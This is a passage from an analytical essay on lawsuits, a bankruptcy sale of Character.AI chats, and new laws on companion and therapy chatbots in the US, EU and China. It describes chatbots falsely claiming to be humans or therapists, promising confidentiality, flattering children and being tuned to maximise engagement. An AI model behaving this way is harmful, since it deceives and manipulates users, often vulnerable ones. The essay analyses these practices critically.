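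The company had already barred users under 18 from open-ended chats in 2025. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes a statement in which the company called its measures "extraordinary steps" and in many respects more conservative than those of its rivals. These measures may reduce the need for an injunction, but they do not resolve claims about earlier conduct. Kentucky's case, like Pennsylvania's, seems to have been unresolved when the company filed for bankruptcy.

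### What the actions attacked

The table sorts the actions by target. Several appear more than once because they combined different claims.

| Target | Actions | Furthest result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Pennsylvania; Texas; the consumer groups' request; part of *Garcia* | Pennsylvania requested an injunction |
| Human identity | *Garcia*, over characters that insisted they were real people | Claim survived a motion to dismiss, then settled |
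| Efficacy | DoNotPay; the Replika complaint to the FTC | Final order against DoNotPay, with $193,000 to pay |
| Safety for minors | Italy; *Garcia*; Kentucky; Texas; the Snap referral | Italian fine, partly for missing age checks |
| Price and renewal | DoNotPay, over features missing from a subscription | Covered by the same final order |
| Data | Italy; the states' objections to selling Character.AI's chats | €5 million fine |
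| Manipulative design | *Garcia*; the Replika complaint; questions in the FTC inquiry | Design claims survived a motion to dismiss, then settled |
| Truth of the insight | None | None |

Italy and the FTC obtained the only final orders in the table, and both orders relied on gaps in the company's paperwork or testing. Luka could not show that it checked users' ages, and DoNotPay could not show that it had tested its service against human lawyers. The operators of Miss Cleo's hotline and Runner's letters also lost on claims that investigators could check. In the newer cases, though, the authorities did not always have to prove a statement false. They could instead show that the company lacked something the law required, such as evidence or a legal ground.

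None of these actions has won on manipulative design alone. *Garcia* came closest, but its design claims covered missing age checks and content filters as well as human-like behaviour, and they concerned a child who died. An adult who only regrets the hours spent with a companion would have a much harder case. The settlement suggests that the defendants did not want to risk a trial, but it does not show which claim worried them most. New state statutes and an FTC proposal of July 2026 address some of these designs directly, so later plaintiffs may not have to rely on product liability law to challenge them.

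None of the actions targeted an AI astrology or life-coaching app. A customer who pays $8.99 for a poor horoscope loses little and may never complain. The cases that went furthest involved a company's claim to match a professional's work, a child, or a breach of data law. An ordinary horoscope app can avoid the first two fairly easily.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and its users' chats

Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. A company in Chapter 11 deals with its debts under court supervision and may sell its assets. Character Technologies' assets included a record of what millions of people had told its characters. Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*.

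Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026) summarises the objections that California and other states raised in November. The sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to registered minors. The files link each chat to a user's profile and include risk scores for users the company had flagged. Some chats are sexual, and in others people confided in characters posing as therapists or physicians.

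One therapist character told testers from two consumer groups, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me." *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) quotes the promise from a court filing by the states. The company could say that this promise was also fiction, since its notice covered everything the characters said. Users would have had trouble knowing that, and unlike the character's medical degree, the secrets they shared were real and were stored in a database.

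The company's written policy matters more in court. The states say the company told users "we do not sell" personal information, while the company argues that its policy already permits the transfer. Both can be accurate, because many companies promise in their privacy policies not to sell data but, further down, allow a transfer if the whole business changes hands. An FTC lawyer would ask about the policy's net impression, and a user who read the promise would probably not expect the chats to be sold at auction.

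If a sale of personal data would break the company's privacy policy, US bankruptcy law requires the court to appoint an ombudsman to advise on the sale before approving it. The Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases asked for one, as did 39 states and the District of Columbia. According to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), at a hearing on 30 October the judge did not require an appointment but encouraged the company to consider one.

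By late November, 42 attorneys general were opposing the sale. Constantin (2026) reported in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* that the only bidder the company had disclosed was one day old when it was picked. Users therefore had no track record for judging who might soon hold their conversations.

Character.ai said in early December that a buyer had bid more than $32 million for its platform at auction, subject to court approval (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). It said the service would keep running and that user data would transfer with the platform, except for the accounts and data of people under 18.

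That price leaves little for anyone the company harmed. According to Garcia's complaint, Google's 2024 deal to license the company's technology was worth $2.7 billion, more than 80 times the winning bid. The bankruptcy pauses most private lawsuits against the company, and people who win damages are generally paid after secured lenders and the costs of the bankruptcy. Conway's decision to keep Google in *Garcia* therefore looks more important, because it left the family with a second defendant that could pay.

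States are better placed than private plaintiffs because bankruptcy law generally lets them continue lawsuits that enforce public-protection laws. Pennsylvania can therefore still seek its injunction, though it could not collect a money judgment outside the bankruptcy. But an injunction against Character Technologies will achieve little if another company runs the service. Buyers in bankruptcy sales usually take the assets free of old claims. The new owner must still obey the law, but a state may have to sue again unless the sale order binds the buyer to safety terms. In October the states asked that any deal cover child safety, age checks and privacy.

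Regulators have protected customer data in a bankruptcy before. In 2000 the FTC sued Toysmart, a failed online toy shop, for offering to sell customer details it had promised never to share. A toy shop's customer list is much less sensitive than months of private conversations with an AI companion, and it is easier to delete than conversations that have been used to train a model.

Jones argues that the court should pause the sale of the chats and the models until it knows how the company built the models, since the company may have had no right to use some of the data. Removing children's accounts would not remove what a model had already learned from their conversations. There is a precedent for going further than a pause. In 2022 the FTC made WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, destroy algorithms it had developed with data collected from children without their parents' permission.

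The exclusion of minors also depends on the company knowing which users are minors. The states' figure of 2.1 million is the number of accounts registered to minors. If a 14-year-old entered an adult's birth date, the company's records would list the child as an adult, and the buyer will get that child's chats along with everyone else's unless the company has identified the account some other way.

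## Statutes and proposed rules for companions, therapy bots and AI advice, 2025 to 2026

In the cases against Replika, DoNotPay and Character.AI, regulators and families relied on general laws about data, advertising, medicine and product safety. Since 2025, lawmakers have also written rules specifically for chatbots. Some require notices, some restrict who may offer therapy, and a few limit how companies may design companion chatbots.

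Three questions help compare these rules. Can an investigator prove a breach from facts, without judging whether the advice was good? Does the rule change what the seller gains by keeping people talking? Would it survive a free-speech challenge in the United States? The answer can easily be yes to two of these questions and no to the third.

### Notices and break reminders

New York's companion law took effect in November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1702* (2025), an operator must tell users that they are "not communicating with a human" at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours while it continues. The opening notice is required no more than once a day. The rule covers adults as well as children, even if nobody is likely to be confused. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the state attorney general can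 seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, but users cannot sue.

Assemblymember Alex Bores defended the reminders in Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots*. He said that people know a companion is an AI but start to treat it as human, and that a reminder "interrupts that process". Experiments so far suggest that telling people what they already know has little effect.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), the state's first companion chatbot law, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI only if a reasonable person would otherwise think it was human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must also remind them every three hours to take a break. All operators must have a protocol for responding to suicidal users. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

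Three hours is long enough that someone who spent 93 minutes a day on Character.AI, the average that Claypool cites, would never see a second notice, even in a single sitting. Both laws are easy to enforce, since an investigator only has to open an account and wait. But a company can comply without changing anything the companion says between notices.

The laws' coverage of advice apps is less clear. SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as one "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and able to sustain a relationship over several interactions. A single personality reading from Lantern, the imaginary app, would not qualify, but its chat adviser probably would if it remembered a user's argument with a partner from the week before. The law exempts bots used only for customer service or for certain kinds of productivity work, but it has no exemption for coaching or entertainment. Nelson Mullins,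 a law firm, describes a similar exclusion in New York for systems used primarily to improve efficiency. A coaching bot that only schedules tasks might fit these exemptions, but one that discusses divorce would be less likely to.

### Where therapy ends and coaching begins

Illinois, Nevada and Utah passed laws on AI therapy in 2025. They draw the boundary in different places.

| State | What the law does | What stays outside it | Maximum fine per violation |
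|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Lets only licensed professionals provide or advertise therapy, and stops them from handing therapeutic conversations to AI | Religious counselling, peer support, and self-help material that does not purport to be therapy | $10,000 |
| Nevada | Bans claims that an AI can provide professional mental health care, and systems programmed specifically to provide it | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care | $15,000 |
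| Utah | Allows mental health chatbots, but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts the use of what people tell them | Tools with only scripted output, such as guided meditations | $2,500 |

Illinois's definition of therapy includes services that improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Read literally, that could cover an app that helps people feel calmer. The exception for self-help material depends on what the material purports to be, which gives sellers a reason to describe their products carefully.

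If Lantern advertised "an AI therapist for your anxiety", that would be risky in all three states. "A coach for stressful weeks" is harder to classify, and "plan your next career move" is probably safe. The same model could give users of all three services the same answers. If one of those users wrote that they had not slept or eaten properly for a month, the quality of the reply would matter far more than the ad's wording.

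Utah's law deals with this better than a test based only on labels, because it also covers a chatbot that a reasonable person would believe can treat or help manage a mental health condition. As under the net-impression test in advertising law, Purpose's "NOT THERAPY" notice would not by itself decide whether the law applies.

The boundary between coaching and treatment is largely the same for software as for people. Life coaches can get certificates from private associations but do not need one to work, and they may discuss procrastination or confidence with any paying client. They can still break the law by treating a mental disorder or using a protected title. This arrangement relies on coaches to recognise when a client needs a clinician. That decision may seldom arise for a human coach with 20 clients, but it will arise every day in an app with 200,000 users.

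Bans on false titles should be safe from a free-speech challenge, but a ban on therapeutic conversation is more vulnerable after *Chiles*. Illinois could reply that it controls who may enter a profession, as states always have. But software cannot qualify for a licence, so a company would argue that Illinois has banned a whole class of conversation.

Lawmakers have shown much less interest in readings. India has a large market for astrology apps, including Astrotalk, but its government said in 2026 that the consumer department had no guidelines for online astrology platforms. General consumer law still applies to them.

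### California's limits on design

California legislators tried to regulate engagement in 2025. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier version of SB 243 would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop a companion from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, or from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". The clause was still in the bill when the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed it that July, but the final law omits it. The clause would have been difficult to apply because even an ordinary question about a user's day encourages a response.

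Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025 and vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill on children's access to companions. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*, wrote that he had largely sided with technology groups that had lobbied hard on both bills. Newsom said AB 1064 could amount to a total ban for minors and promised to work on another bill.

That bill was SB 1119, or Adam's Law, which Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. It is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Most of the new duties begin on 1 July 2027 and protect users under 18. The full text is on the legislation-tracking site GovBuddy (*SB 1119*, 2026).

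By default, a child may chat for at most an hour at a time and two hours a day, and the chatbot may not send push notifications or, in most cases, carry memories between conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from saying certain things. Breaches of some rules are much easier to prove than others.

| Rule for child users | How an investigator could check it |
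|---|---|
| A session lasts an hour at most | Usage logs or a test account |
| No "suggesting the child needs to return frequently" | Repeated test conversations |
| No purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | Test conversations and payment records |
| No claim to understand the child through a "special or unique relationship" | Repeated test conversations |
| No "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context" | Test conversations, plus a judgement about how much praise was deserved |

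SB 1119's rule on special relationships covers statements such as "I understand you as nobody else does," which cannot be checked. Regulators have usually left such claims alone. Under SB 1119, a prosecutor does not have to show that the claim is false, only that the company failed to take reasonable measures to stop its chatbot from making it. The old fortune-telling bans also required no proof of falsity, but California's rule protects only children and covers only a narrow kind of statement.

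Legislators also changed how the bill dealt with sycophancy. The version in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) defined it as validating a user's preferences "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". An investigator would have needed the company's experiment records to prove that purpose or effect. The final wording about flattery drops the link to engagement, so a transcript may be enough evidence, but a court must now decide how much praise is too much. The final wording also covers a chatbot that flatters children unintentionally, which the earlier definition might have missed.

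Penalties reach $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. A negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could therefore cost up to $50 million, more than the extra revenue from many engagement features. Families can also sue, but only over actual harm. A financial loss must exceed $1,000, and an emotional injury must amount to serious distress.

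Companies can limit their exposure by excluding children, which removes most of the duties but still requires an age check. They can also limit it by giving every user the children's protections instead of determining ages, but adults would then get the time limits too. Most companies that sell to adults will presumably prefer the age check.

SB 1119 deletes SB 243's special duties towards known minors, including the break reminder. New California laws usually take effect on 1 January, but the replacement duties don't start until July. As enacted, the law therefore seems to leave minors without either set of rules for the first half of 2027.

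Another California bill, SB 300, did not become law. The version in GovBuddy's *SB 300* (2026) would have tightened SB 243's rules on sexual content for minors and had little to do with engagement. It passed a committee 13 to 0, but on 30 August 2026, a day before the deadline for passing bills, an assembly member had it moved to the inactive file. The reason may be that SB 1119 was by then set to delete the clause SB 300 would have amended.

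### Connecticut, Europe and China

Connecticut enacted SB 5 in May 2026. DLA Piper's *Unpacking SB5* (2026) counts it as the seventh state law on companion chatbots, after those of New York, California, Washington, Oregon, Idaho and Iowa, and describes a potential ban on providing chatbots to children. According to Hunton (2026), operators must respond to expressions of self-harm, disclose that the companion is AI if users could reasonably mistake it for a person, and avoid "anthropomorphic deception". A chatbot that claims to have had a childhood would be an obvious target of the deception rule, but a warm tone is much harder to call deceptive. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the attorney general alone enforces most of the Act, so much will depend on which cases that office chooses.

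Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Article 5 bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

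Article 5 requires significant harm, so it would be hard to use against the goodbye messages that De Freitas and colleagues studied, which kept people chatting for at most about 80 extra seconds. Under the Act's preamble, harm can accumulate, so a regulator could add up a year of such messages to one user, but it would still have to connect them to a serious injury. Loneliness is not on the list of vulnerabilities, but social situation is, and a recently widowed user might argue that this includes their loneliness.

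In 2025 the European Commission consulted on a Digital Fairness Act, which could regulate addictive design and manipulative interfaces without requiring proof of significant harm.

China's internet regulator went further in draft rules on human-like AI services, published in December 2025. The draft would require providers to remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and would bar them from making psychological dependence or the replacement of social contact a design goal. Providers would also have to let people leave an emotional companionship service easily. A companion that describes grabbing a departing user's arm would be hard to reconcile with that last duty. Investigators could look for forbidden design goals in a company's plans and product tests, but a careful company would leave no written record of them.

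### What industry and civil libertarians object to

Trade associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 1119 unless legislators amended it, calling it too prescriptive and burdensome. TechNet, an industry group, complained that the bill overlapped with SB 243, and the American Innovators Network said its costs would fall disproportionately on start-ups. The final text addresses some of these objections by removing the overlapping duties, spacing the audits two years apart, and exempting companies with revenue below $500 million from audits until 2032.

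Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that OpenAI supported the law. A large company can absorb compliance costs more easily than a small rival, so OpenAI's support does not show that the costs are low. Adam Raine's parents, quoted by the Office of Senator Padilla, said that companies had released companions to children with "vastly inadequate" protections. Other supporters thought the bill was too weak. A teachers' union wanted a clear ban on simulated friendship with children, but the final law forbids only simulated romance and certain claims about the relationship. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, wanted the protections to cover adults too.

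The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, requested a veto of a separate bill on social media, arguing that it defined "addictive features" so broadly that it would in effect ban under-16s from social media and cut them off from essential information. Companion laws carry a similar risk, because a company may find it cheaper to exclude teenagers than to redesign its product for them. The chatbot may be the only place where some of those teenagers feel able to ask about abuse at home. SB 1119 expressly allows chatbots to give children information about abuse and neglect, but this doesn't help teenagers who are excluded from the product.

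The main constitutional dispute is whether a chatbot's output is anyone's speech. Staff of the California Assembly committee adopted the position of law professor Cass Sunstein, who wrote that if AI "is operating on its own, it can be stopped" without violating the First Amendment. The staff reasoned that a language model generates text word by word and does not deliver a message a person had already composed.

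That argument is strongest when nobody chose what the chatbot would say, so it gives less support to rules on design, which try to regulate characters that a company has carefully shaped. The committee's own analysis quotes Eugene Volokh and other scholars, who accept that when people "meticulously craft" output to reflect their views, it may convey their ideas. A state could answer that a company expresses no idea when it uses whichever version keeps children chatting longest. This seems right for an automated test of two goodbye messages, but less so for a character that a novelist has spent months writing.

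The staff also argued that the bill mostly covers statements that an adult would probably be liable for making to a child. This is a good defence of the rules on self-harm and sexual content, but not of those on flattery, because nobody is liable for overpraising a teenager. In 2011 the US Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, so the state cannot assume that courts will uphold a restriction just because it is meant to protect children. The time limits are safer because they apply regardless of what the chatbot says, but a company could still argue that limiting access to a conversation burdens speech.

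### The FTC's proposal on steering

On 1 July 2026 the FTC asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about AI companies that distort their systems' answers to serve "undisclosed ideological objectives". Both commissioners who voted approved the request. A December 2025 executive order had directed the agency to explain how deception law applies to state laws that require companies to alter truthful AI outputs, and the FTC singled out Colorado's AI Act.

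Under this theory, when a company represents, openly or by implication, that its AI aims to give accurate answers, reasonable consumers rely on that. If the company secretly steers the answers towards another aim, it misleads them about the product. The FTC's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) adds that a company may avoid deception through "truthful, non-misleading representations about the aims of its model", and that obeying a state law does not excuse deception.

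Earlier FTC cases about AI mostly concerned false claims about what a product could do, as in the case against DoNotPay. Steptoe, a law firm, interprets the proposal as extending deception law to how a company designs and optimises its model. FDD, a Washington think tank, offered a reason for this wider view in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), which argues that the integrity of AI systems has become a consumer-protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance.

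Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation make the fullest free-speech criticism in *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They imagine an agency telling newspapers that, because they claim to report the truth, they must drop any undisclosed ideological aim or print a prominent disclaimer, which few people would call consumer protection. The groups also argue that the proposal takes sides, because its examples of distortion include correcting "historical injustices" and pursuing "equity".

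They also raise the more practical problem that a model has no neutral state to which its developer could return it, because every useful chatbot is shaped by choices about training and behaviour. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) makes much the same objection. The FTC also cited no survey of what consumers expect. Its footnotes quote developers making different promises, including xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking", which suggests that buyers can already choose between systems with different declared aims.

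Consumer and civil rights groups disputed the premise that reducing bias makes a system less accurate. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* said that premise contradicts more than a decade of research. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), which eight other organisations signed, urged the FTC to withdraw its proposed policy.

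The FTC could answer that a company may steer its model as it likes if it tells customers. But the proposal might require a company to say that it had put ideology before accuracy, and few companies would accept that as a fair description of their work. That is not the factual, uncontroversial kind of disclosure that *NIFLA* allows. The agency would have a stronger case against a company whose model had a specific hidden instruction that contradicted a specific promise.

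The comment period closed on 31 July 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Policy statement addressing suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems* (2026) lists processing the comments as the latest step. Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC reads existing law. It would not bind courts, and the critics doubt it could displace state law.

### Would the theory cover tuning for engagement?

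The FTC framed its proposal around ideology, so applying it to engagement is an inference. Inside Privacy (2026) describes the proposal more generally as concerned with undisclosed objectives that differ from what users reasonably expect, and engagement can be such an objective.

Suppose Lantern advertises that its coach "puts your goals first". The company tests two versions, one that tells users when they have reached their goal and no longer need the coach, and one that always suggests something new to work on. After three months, 60% of users renew with the first and 68% with the second, so Lantern keeps the second without telling anyone why.

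Each part of a deception case has a plausible basis here. The slogan describes the coach's aim, and the test records show that Lantern chose it for another reason. The information would probably matter to buyers, as it did to Erlei's customers. Lantern could call the slogan puffery, or argue that a version that keeps finding new goals is a better coach. The second argument would fail if Lantern's staff had noted that users were paying for advice they did not need.

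Without the slogan, the case depends on what buyers expect. People who pay for a coach probably expect to be told when they are done, as patients do with a physiotherapist. Users of a companion may already assume that the company wants them to keep chatting, so failing to disclose this is less likely to mislead them. A horoscope app's maker could argue that its users also know it wants them to keep coming back. The FTC would need surveys to show otherwise, and critics have already faulted it for offering none.

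The free-speech objection is weaker here than against the original proposal. An interest in honest disclosure of commercial aims does not favour one political view, and Lantern would have to disclose a fact in its files, such as "We chose this version because more users renewed", rather than a belief. Public Knowledge and its co-signatories argue that a developer's choice of objectives is expressive, but they accept that the FTC has ample authority over marketing claims and suggest that states might lawfully require companies to publish a model's system prompt. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some transparency of that kind.

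However, publishing Lantern's system prompt would not reveal its tendency toward endless coaching. The prompt might contain only sensible instructions about setting goals, while the tendency came from how the company chose between versions in testing. A useful disclosure would have to include what the company measured in those tests.

### How the tools compare

The last column of the table assumes that American courts treat at least some chatbot output as speech.

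| Tool | Can facts prove a breach? | Does it change the seller's incentive? | Would it survive a free-speech challenge? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Yes | No | Probably |
| Ban on claiming to be a therapist | Yes | Little, because sellers can switch to "wellness" | Probably |
| Ban on therapy by software | Partly, because coaching overlaps with therapy | Yes, by closing a market | Uncertain |
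| Time limits and no notifications for children | Yes | Yes, by capping what extra engagement can earn | Perhaps |
| Ban on flattering children | Partly | Yes, if regulators test for it | Doubtful |
| Ban on harmful manipulation, as in the EU | Rarely, because harm is hard to trace | Yes, if enforced | Doubtful for a US copy that turned on what the chatbot says |
| Disclosure of what the company tuned for | Yes, with access to its records | Only if customers act on it | Probably, if purely factual |

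The time limits come closest to passing all three tests. As with Britain's caps on premium-rate calls, nobody has to judge the conversation to enforce them, and they also work when the app is free or charges a flat fee. But they count an hour of homework help the same as an hour with a clingy companion chatbot. California leaves that problem to parents, who can raise the limit.

An adult has no such person to set the limit, and a legislature that set one would be deciding how long adults may talk to software. A default limit that users could switch off would be easier to defend, although the people who most needed it might be the first to switch it off. For now, Californians lose most of the protections of Adam's Law when they turn 18. After that, a companion may remember everything they tell it, send them notifications at night and claim to understand them better than anyone else does.
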